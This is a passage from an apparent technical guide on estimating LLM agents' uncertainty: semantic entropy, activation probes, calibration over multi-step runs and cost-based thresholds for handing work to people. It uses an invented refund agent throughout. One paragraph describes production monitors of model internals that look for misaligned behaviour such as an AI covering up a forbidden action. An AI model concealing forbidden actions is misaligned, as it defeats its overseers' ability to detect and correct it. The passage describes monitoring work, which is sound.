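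The entropy depends on how the second model groups the answers. If it treated "14 days" and "two weeks" as different answers, splitting the group of six into four and two, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28. Long answers are especially hard to group because two of them may agree on some claims and not on others. Entropy also isn't a probability of error. To find out how often answers at 0.90 nats are wrong, the team needs labelled cases and a recalibration step as part of setting a threshold.

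Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, plus the cost of comparing them. If each answer cost two cents, sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 requests would cost $200, the same as one wrong refund. The delay may matter more than the cost when a customer is waiting. Sampling can stop early if the first few answers agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated such a rule, which used about 20 samples on average instead of 50 without increasing the error rate of the majority answer.

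### Mistakes that repeat

Now suppose the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 last month, but the agent still has the old policy page in its input. It answers "30 days" all ten times. The semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers, and sampling another hundred wouldn't help. Comparing answers can detect arbitrary errors, such as guesses at a stranger's birthday, because nothing leads the model to the same wrong date each time, but it misses systematic errors, where an outdated document, a common misconception or a misread question leads to the same mistake every time.

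Ding's study shows how common such errors can be on hard questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely reduced the risk of error.

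For 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 on them got a confidently wrong result. The participants wrote their own prompts, so different wording didn't remove these errors. Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. The participants didn't record the exact model versions, but in a smaller rerun on recorded versions, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's but no more accurate.

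Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. A team can run the same test on an agent by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it sees two purchases.

More recent models showed a similar pattern in a small check with 48 questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was slightly more accurate overall, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

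Asking a model from another company is only a partial solution. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding estimates that they would match by chance about 38% of the time.

### Probes

A model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, between reading a prompt and writing a token. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers accompany mistakes. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. Training a probe usually takes thousands of labelled examples and requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Once trained, a simple probe requires almost no extra computation to run.

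In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that a classifier trained on a model's internal activity could detect when the model was producing false statements. A later paper, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. A model may therefore contain information about its own errors that doesn't affect the percentage it reports, so a classifier trained on internal activity might be more informative than asking the model how confident it is.

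In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The researchers prompted models for detailed text on subjects such as medicine and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. Each probe learned to give every token a probability of belonging to an invented item, and an item's score is the highest probability among its tokens. This lets a system flag a false citation while the model is still writing.

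The researchers compared two kinds of probe with scores that need no training. A LoRA probe also adds a small set of trained weights inside the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. The AUROC figures below are for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
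| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, where the researchers had to adapt semantic entropy. On short answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92), so training a probe isn't always worth the effort. The researchers didn't train the probes on mathematics or the medical prompts, which suggests that the probes learned something more general than how to spot a fake name.

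A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. On LongFact, the LoRA probe flagged 72% of invented items when its threshold was set to flag 10% of genuine ones. If 100 of 1,000 items were invented, it would flag 72 of those along with 90 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production use. They also made Llama abstain whenever the probe's score was too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers.

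The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probes can miss false relations between real things, such as a real judge credited with another judge's ruling.

A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from another, with AUROC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A team that uses a closed commercial model could therefore pass that model's answers through an open model with a probe attached, though this means running a second model.

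For an agent, a wrong tool call may do more harm than an invented name. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect calls with the wrong tool or the wrong inputs, and results the model made up without calling the tool. They removed the correct call from recorded conversations, had a model produce its own, and labelled the new call a hallucination if it didn't match the original. The probes use the model's activations for the tool's name, its inputs and the end of the call, so the software can block a suspect call, such as a payment, before executing it.

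On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe classified 86% of 2,411 calls correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 76%, since that share of the calls was correct. The probe caught only 53% of the hallucinated calls, but 86% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated. On Qwen-7B, it classified 74% of calls correctly, worse than the 83% from never flagging anything.

Sampling worked better in the same study. Checking whether repeated calls agreed caught 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's hallucinated calls with essentially no false alarms. The paper reports higher recall for its probe, but that figure is an average that includes the correct calls. The probe does use less compute, since the model doesn't have to generate anything again. A refund agent could sample repeatedly only before it pays out money, when the extra compute is easiest to justify.

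AI companies are also starting to monitor models' internal activity in their own products. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on tools that translate this activity into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for misaligned behaviour, such as covering up a forbidden action, so their record isn't direct evidence of how well probes detect factual errors.

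### Comparing the signals

Studies disagree about which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions. Xiong and colleagues found agreement better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that which signal is best can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same.

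Ding's small comparison on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, didn't show that any one signal was clearly best either. The expected calibration error was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The model gave a readable confidence on only 39 of the 50 questions. Averaging the rankings from all three signals reduced the calibration error to 0.13, so combining them is worth trying.

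Comparing the same signal across different models is harder, because a model's accuracy affects its score. If two models claim 100% confidence in every answer and are right 90% and 60% of the time, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.40, even though they express confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, correct for this, for instance by comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In their tests, the model that had seemed better calibrated often came out worse after the correction. The same problem makes it hard to tell how much of the larger models' advantage on ConfidenceBench comes from better self-knowledge.

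A team choosing a signal for one agent can avoid this problem by scoring the same answers with each method, but it still needs enough wrong answers to compare them. With 20 errors among about 180 answers, an AUROC of 0.77 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so only large differences are informative. The table below lists what to try first, depending on access and budget.

| Access | Extra cost per answer | Signal to try | Main weakness |
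|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A few words | Stated confidence | Often close to the maximum, right or wrong |
| Text only | Several more answers, plus grouping | Agreement or semantic entropy | Misses mistakes that repeat |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Probability or entropy of the tokens that matter | Depends on wording and length |
| Token probabilities | One short call | P(True) | The model lacks the same facts when it checks itself |
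| Model internals and thousands of labelled examples | Almost none after training | Linear probe | May miss kinds of error absent from its training examples |
| Text only, plus an open model with a trained probe | One pass through the open model | Probe on the other model's text | Slightly less accurate, and the open model may lack the relevant knowledge |

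## Estimating uncertainty across a run of many steps

The scores in the previous section cover one answer or one tool call, but an agent may need dozens of correct steps to finish a task. The simplest way to get from the steps to the run is to multiply. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If errors are independent and any single error makes the run fail, an agent that is 99% accurate on each step would fail on about 40% of 50-step runs. At 98% accuracy, it would fail on about 64%.

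This calculation assumes that each step has a true success rate of 99%, that the steps are independent and that a single failed step ruins the run. Real agents usually violate all three assumptions, and some of these violations make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

### Why multiplying step confidences fails

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even if each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that takes two steps and reports 50% confidence in each. Suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds. In both cases each step succeeds half the time, as the agent reported,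 and multiplying the two confidences gives 25%.

The product leaves out how the outcomes of the steps depend on one another. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives an 81% chance that both succeed, but with a correlation of 0.5 the true chance is 85.5%. Correlation can have a much larger effect over a long run. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole run's success rate can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 99%, if all the steps fail together.

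An agent's failures probably tend to happen together, because later steps build on earlier ones. If a refund agent opens the wrong customer's account, most of what it does next will be wrong too. This concentrates the failures in fewer runs, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that a run has no failures.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step overestimates the run's chance of success if the agent is overconfident. If it reports 99% confidence in each of 50 independent steps but is right only 97% of the time, the product is 61%, while the true chance of success is 22%. An error of two percentage points per step grows to 39 points over the run.

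There is an exact way to multiply, which uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 succeeded) × …

This formula holds however the steps depend on one another. But an agent's confidence in step 20 is based on its input at that point, which may include a mistake it hasn't noticed, so its reported confidences aren't generally the values the formula requires.

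Even the exact formula gives only the chance that no step fails, and agents can recover from failed steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refund takes five tool calls and each fails 10% of the time. Multiplying gives a 59% chance that no call fails. If the agent notices four out of five failures and retries those calls once, with the same 90% success rate, each call eventually succeeds 97% of the time and the whole run succeeds 87% of the time.

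Lin and colleagues measured both distortions. In one experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated mathematics or trivia questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. Calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 when the researchers multiplied the confidences. In the only condition with a measurable correlation between errors, compounded overconfidence had an effect of 0.468 on the estimate, compared with 0.048 for dependence between the questions. However, errors had little chance to spread because the questions were unrelated.

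Errors spread more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores in up to 50 steps. In 512 runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave a prediction of 49% of runs with no wrong step by step 20, but 62% had none. By step 50, the prediction was 14% and the true figure was 27%.

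Among these runs, the agent recovered in about 60% of those with a wrong step, meaning it later got as close to the goal as it had been before. But only 10% of the runs with a wrong step succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agent used undoing the damage. On average, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through the run, and the agent's confidence in that action was 86%.

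### Calibration by position in the run

Instead of multiplying step scores, a team can ask the agent at several checkpoints how likely the whole run is to succeed. However, a single calibration error computed across all the checkpoints can still be misleading.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests, gets 100 wrong and reports a 90% chance of success at every step. At the first step, it is perfectly calibrated. It finishes 800 requests within three steps and gets 40 of them wrong. The other 200 take longer, and it gets 60 of them wrong. At the fourth step, it still reports 90%, but only 70% of the remaining runs will succeed. If the team pools the 1,000 forecasts from the first step with the 200 from the fourth, 87% of them come from successful runs. The pooled calibration error is about three percentage points, even though the agent is overconfident by 20 points on the longer requests,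 which most need checking.

Lin and colleagues found a larger shift in real runs. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The agent could look up articles for up to six steps, and at each step it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. The pooled calibration error was 0.125, but the agent's estimates were on average 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth.

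They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same questions. It was more accurate but worse calibrated, with a pooled error of 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. The table also includes the two models tested in ALFWorld. A positive gap means the average forecast was higher than the success rate.

| Model and task | Success rate | Pooled calibration error | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
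|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30 | +83 |

All four were more overconfident late in the run, when a mistaken agent may be about to do something it can't undo. Correcting the forecasts with a single curve for all steps reduced the pooled error on the first HotpotQA test from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

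Forecasts about a whole run can be biased differently from an agent's confidence in its individual steps. In ALFWorld, both models were on average underconfident about their next action, but late in the run they were badly overconfident about the run as a whole. A team that uses both signals has to check each separately.

The researchers also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. In the refund example, this baseline would give 90% at the first step and 70% at the fourth, and would be perfectly calibrated at both. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the baseline had a lower calibration error than the agent's forecasts (0.046 against 0.125). AUROC, which measures how well a score separates successes from failures, was slightly higher for the agent's forecasts (0.59 against 0.56), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini's forecasts separated successes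 from failures better than the baseline did, but were much worse calibrated.

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted outcomes better than the models' forecasts on every measure. Its AUROC was 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen's forecasts, and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's. An AUROC of 0.29 is worse than chance, so a supervisor would have done better to ignore Llama's forecasts. The step number works well here because failing runs continue towards the 50-step limit while successful ones finish early. But every run at step 20 gets the same score, so the step number can't help a supervisor choose between two runs at the same step.

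These experiments have serious limits. On HotpotQA, 201 of the 300 Qwen runs took exactly three steps and only 15 reached a sixth step. Gemini's late gap comes from 13 checkpoints. The long runs come from two small models in one simulated environment, and the researchers lost 96 of the 512 planned Llama runs to a time limit. It seems safe to conclude that calibration can change a lot during a run, but not that every agent becomes overconfident by a similar amount.

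### How tools affect confidence

An agent might become overconfident late in a run because it has gathered more material, even if that material doesn't answer the question. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how search and code tools affect confidence. They compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. For a fair comparison, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong. The table gives the average confidence in those wrong answers.

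| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because code can visibly fail. A faulty program may crash or return an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares a few words with the question can look like evidence. However, prompting the model to use code also made it less accurate on all three mathematics tests.

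The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. It also covers only one small model, which was still at least 87% confident in its wrong answers after using code. Search can't fully explain late overconfidence, since the agents in ALFWorld became overconfident without searching the web.

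Xuan and colleagues group database queries with code as tools that give structured and repeatable feedback. That feedback doesn't always help the refund agent, which gets an error if it misspells a query but not if it writes a valid query about the wrong customer.

### Comparing scores for finished runs

Bouchard and Chauhan made the broadest comparison covered here of signals other than the agent's own forecast. They tested five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks from four sets. One set tests sequences of tool calls, and in the other three the agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The benchmarks score each run as a success or failure, mostly by checking the agent's actions and their effects.

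Their three families of score adapt the methods for single answers. The first combines the token probabilities of each action, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. The second has the model read the record of its own run, up to its final action, and judge whether it succeeded. The third runs the task three more times and measures agreement by whether the agent used the same kinds of action, whether its final messages were compatible, or whether a second model judged the outcomes to be the same.

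| Score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | One call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and six comparisons by a small model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between outcomes | Three runs and three calls to a second model | 0.69 | 0.87 |

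Agreement between actions did best on average, but it was barely ahead of self-assessment and required running every task four times instead of once. The averages also overstate how well the scores would work in practice, because they use the best version of each score for each model and task set, which a team could identify only after seeing the results.

The confidence intervals are wide. They typically extended about 0.10 on either side of the AUROC in task sets where a model had at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and about 0.17 in the rest. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score was higher than the best self-assessment score for all five models, but the difference was clear for only one.

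Scores based on token probabilities were the least predictable. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, averaging a score over the run gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action's score gave 0.23. Of 240 combinations of model, task set and scoring rule, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, so a team that chose a rule without testing it could send its best runs for review.

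Comparing final messages worked worst on average. If the refund agent ends all four runs with "Your refund is on its way", the messages agree whether or not it sent any money. Comparing outcomes can also fail when the agent rarely succeeds. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11% of the telecoms tasks, so its runs often agreed because they had all failed, and the AUROC for agreement between outcomes was 0.34.

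All these scores are for completed runs. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried a version that could work during a run, resampling only GPT-4o mini's next action from the record so far. On the airline tasks, its AUROC was at most 0.59. Much of the information in the full comparison therefore seems to come from how the runs develop afterwards. A live refund agent can't safely repeat whole runs to get that information, because each repeat might pay the customer again.

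### Learning from the steps

Other methods try to learn which steps matter. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step an uncertainty u, based on its token probabilities, and a weight w. For a run of N steps, they compute:

run uncertainty = √((1/N) × Σ (w × u)²)

Squaring gives the most uncertain steps more influence. If nine steps have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 0.8, all with a weight of 1, the ordinary average is 0.17 but this formula gives 0.27. A step's weight depends on how far the agent has strayed from the question and how badly the tool's result fits the action. In the main version, a small statistical model uses these two distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. Training this model requires examples in which someone has labelled the agent's state at each step.

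Zhao and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 20% on three sets of questions, compared with scores designed for single answers. Their formula takes a kind of average, so 50 equally uncertain steps get the same score as five. The score therefore isn't a probability that the run will fail. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted the idea to their own tasks and got an average AUROC of about 0.43 on the customer service sets, which is worse than chance. Their runs lacked the labels that the original method needs, so this wasn't a direct test of it.

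*UProp* (2025) looks at where the agent could have acted differently. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method samples alternative decisions at each step and estimates how much of the variation comes from something the model doesn't know. With θ for the unknown factors, it adds up the contributions of the individual decisions:

I(θ; all actions | starting point) = Σ I(θ; action t | everything before step t)

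Here, I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A step contributes little if the agent was choosing between equally good ways to do the same thing, and a lot if its choice depended on a missing fact. The main drawback is the number of samples required. Drawing ten at each of 50 steps, for example, would take 500 generations.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration avoids the extra sampling. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a run. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it is at the start and end, and how long the run and its steps are. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number, turns them into a probability of success:

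confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

One version of the regression sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. This matters because labelled runs are expensive, and a model with too many inputs will fit chance patterns in a small sample. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, the simple regression had lower and steadier errors than neural networks.

| Test | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
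|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam was large, but the AUROC hardly changed. The method's estimates came to reflect that the agent was usually wrong on these questions, without becoming much better at identifying the ones it got right. The gains on the other two tests are more useful for deciding which runs to check.

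The learned weights don't always work on other tasks. A model trained on SimpleQA worked about as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.304, against 0.102 for a model trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of harder tasks for agents. Its calibration error was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.65 against 0.69). A team with access to token probabilities could start with such a general version and retrain it after labelling enough of its own runs.

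### Scoring a run while it can still be stopped

Many of these scores use information that is available only after the run ends. On HotpotQA, for example, Lin and colleagues found that adding the final number of steps to their baseline raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. A team that wants a warning before the refund agent pays out could build a score as follows.

1. Choose the checkpoints in advance. For the refund agent, these might be the moment after it identifies the order and the moment before it sends a payment command. The choice shouldn't depend on the score, or the test will cover an unrepresentative set of moments.

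2. At each checkpoint, record only what is available then. This can include the step number, any failed tool calls, the agent's forecast for the whole run and, if the provider reveals them, the token probabilities of the order number and amount. The agent's forecast should come from a separate question, because confidence in the next action may have a different bias.

3. Collect runs without letting the new score stop any of them, while leaving existing safeguards in place. Label the outcomes in the same way as for the baseline. If the score stopped doubtful runs during this stage, the team would never learn how many of them would have succeeded.

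4. Fit a simple model, such as a logistic regression, and test it on different runs. All checkpoints from one run must go into the same group, because they share an outcome. With 200 runs and only 20 failures, two or three inputs are probably as many as the data can support. More labels may fix calibration without improving separation. In Lin and colleagues' tests, 25 labelled runs were often enough to improve calibration, but even 200 barely changed the AUROC.

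5. Report the average forecast, the actual success rate and the number of runs separately for each checkpoint. Compare the score with the step number alone, using calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. At a single checkpoint where every run has the same step number, the score has to beat an AUROC of 0.5. If it doesn't, it can't help to choose which of those runs to stop.

6. Once the score is in use, have ordinary software calculate it before executing the agent's next command. For the refund agent, the software would hold the payment command until it had the score. If the shop can afford more computation at this point, it can run the rest of the task several times in a copy of the database, where repeated payments don't move any money, and add the agreement between those runs to the score.

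## Setting the threshold for acting, asking, handing over or stopping

Software that holds a payment command until it has a confidence score also needs a rule for what to do next. The simplest rule is a threshold, the confidence below which the system doesn't answer or act on its own. To set one, a team needs scores that match real success rates and an estimate of how bad each outcome would be.

### Recalibrating the score

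Recalibration replaces a raw score with the success rate that similar scores had on labelled cases. These cases should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to build the score. The logistic method, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to the raw score z:

recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Because this method fits only two numbers, a few hundred cases are often enough, but it assumes that the true relationship follows this S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has a lower success rate. If an agent was right in 80% of 50 cases scored 0.7 but only 76% of 50 cases scored 0.8, both groups get 78%. Isotonic regression can fit more shapes, but it needs more data and gives the same score to some cases that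 previously had different scores.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the logistic method on Qwen3-14B. They recalibrated the model's P(True) scores on 500 held-out TriviaQA questions. On new TriviaQA questions, the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.314 to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.78, because a rising logistic curve doesn't change the order of the scores. Recalibration can also show that a score is too weak for a strict threshold. At 85%, the system released only two of 2,000 answers.

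Recalibration can fail when the cases change. Terven and colleagues applied the same curve to another set of questions, NQ-Open, without refitting it. At a threshold of 65%, no more than 35% of released answers should be wrong. The error rate was 23% on TriviaQA but 63% on NQ-Open. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, so the true rates are probably lower, but the curve clearly didn't transfer well. A new refund policy, product line or model version could also make a refund agent's curve inaccurate. The shop should keep labelling a random sample of recent cases, including ones the agent handled alone, and refit the curve when it no longer matches the results.

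### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses λ points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If a correct answer scores one point and abstaining scores zero, an agent should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold set by the penalty for errors. The threshold is 50% if an error loses one point and 90% if it loses nine. Most benchmarks don't penalize errors, so their threshold is zero. Developers can also use this scoring rule as a reward in training.

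For the refund agent, the costs are in dollars. A wrong refund costs $200 and review by a person costs $8 (both figures are invented). If the reviewer is always right, the agent should hand a request over when:

(1 − p) × $200 > $8

This means the agent hands over a refund when its confidence is below 96%. The points formula gives the same threshold. Compared with a review, a correct refund saves $8 and a wrong one loses $192, which is 24 times as much, so the threshold is 24/25, or 96%.

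The table applies this rule to the 1,000 invented requests used earlier to measure calibration.

| Stated confidence | Recalibrated | Requests | Expected loss if the agent acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 600 | $6 | Act |
| 90% | 85% | 300 | $30 | Hand over |
| 70% | 63% | 100 | $74 | Hand over |

The agent makes 18 mistakes in the top row, which cost $3,600, and the 400 reviews cost $3,200. The total is $6,800, compared with $20,000 if the agent acts on everything and $8,000 if a person reviews everything. Recalibration doesn't change any decision here, but it would if a review cost $5. The agent would then act, because its stated confidence of 99% implies an expected loss of only $2, when it should hand over because the real expected loss is $6.

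A single threshold is also wrong if the stakes vary. If a mistaken refund for a kettle costs only $30, review is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 27%. It is better to compute the expected loss for each request than to apply the 96% threshold to all of them.

A team may have safeguards that are cheaper than human review. *CASEL* (2026) chooses between safeguards by comparing the expected harm each one prevents with its cost. Suppose an automated check costs 50 cents, stops 70% of wrong refunds and never blocks a correct one. In the top row, it would reduce the expected cost per request from $6 to $2.30, including the check. In the middle row, the expected cost with the check would be $9.50, so an $8 human review would still be cheaper. Using the check for the top row and human review for the rest would reduce the total to $4,580.

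### When the reviewer can be wrong

The 96% threshold is an example of Chow's rule, from 1970. As Lin and colleagues state it, if an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the best policy is to answer when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − c. Here c is 8/200, or 0.04. The rule assumes that the probabilities are right and that abstaining always costs the same.

The expected cost of handing a case to a person depends on how likely that person is to make a mistake, and learning to defer takes this into account. The agent hands over a case when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the review fee. If the agent has a 15% chance of error, its expected loss is $30. A reviewer who gets 5% of such cases wrong has an expected loss of $10, or $18 with the $8 review fee, so the agent should hand over the case. If the reviewer gets 12% wrong, the total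 is $32 and the agent should keep it.

The cases where the agent is least confident aren't always the best ones to hand over. A blurred photo of a broken kettle, for example, may be as hard for a reviewer as for the agent. To decide which cases to hand over, a team needs both the agent's and the reviewers' error rates on different kinds of case.

### Whether stepping in would help

During a run, the choice also depends on what can still be repaired. Suppose two refund runs each have an 80% chance of ending in a $200 mistake, so a threshold on risk would treat them alike. In one, the agent has picked the wrong order but hasn't paid yet, so an $8 review prevents an expected loss of $160. In the other, the agent has already sent the money and nobody can recover it, so a review would only add $8 to the loss.

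The quantity that separates them is the intervention advantage, the expected benefit of stepping in compared with letting the agent continue:

advantage = expected utility if someone intervenes now − expected utility if the agent continues

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions based on the score.

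They then trained one controller to predict failure and another on the results of the different actions. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, the failure-based controller handed over 48% of runs and had a success rate of 37%. The controller trained on action results handed over 35% and had a success rate of 45%. Handing over every run gave a success rate of 40%. The agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gains were small in offline tests on two sets of reasoning questions, so the benefit probably won't be as large for every agent.

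Interventions can also ruin runs that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. With f for the failure rate without intervention, r for the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d for the share of successful runs that it breaks:

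change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

Intervention therefore helps only when f > d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the failure rate had to be above 82%. It was 89%, and intervention helped by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. The refund agent fails on only 10% of requests, so even warnings that rescued half of those runs would do net harm if they broke more than 5.6% of the successful ones. A 50-request pilot would contain only about five failures, so the shop would need a larger pilot to estimate r.

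It is also hard to tell at which step of a run to intervene. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, produced about 82,000 alternative endings to 1,864 runs by giving the agent one of four kinds of help at every step before the last. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, uncertainty scores identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within failing runs, the best score's ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the improvement from one kind of help. A monitor trained on the measured outcomes, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb, raised task scores by 7.8 points on average.

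Waiting until the end of a run to intervene can work better when the task is safe to repeat. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), restarting low-confidence runs after they finished did better than intervening midway, for both models and on all three benchmarks. This wouldn't suit the refund agent, which would already have paid the refund.

### Choosing a response to the doubt

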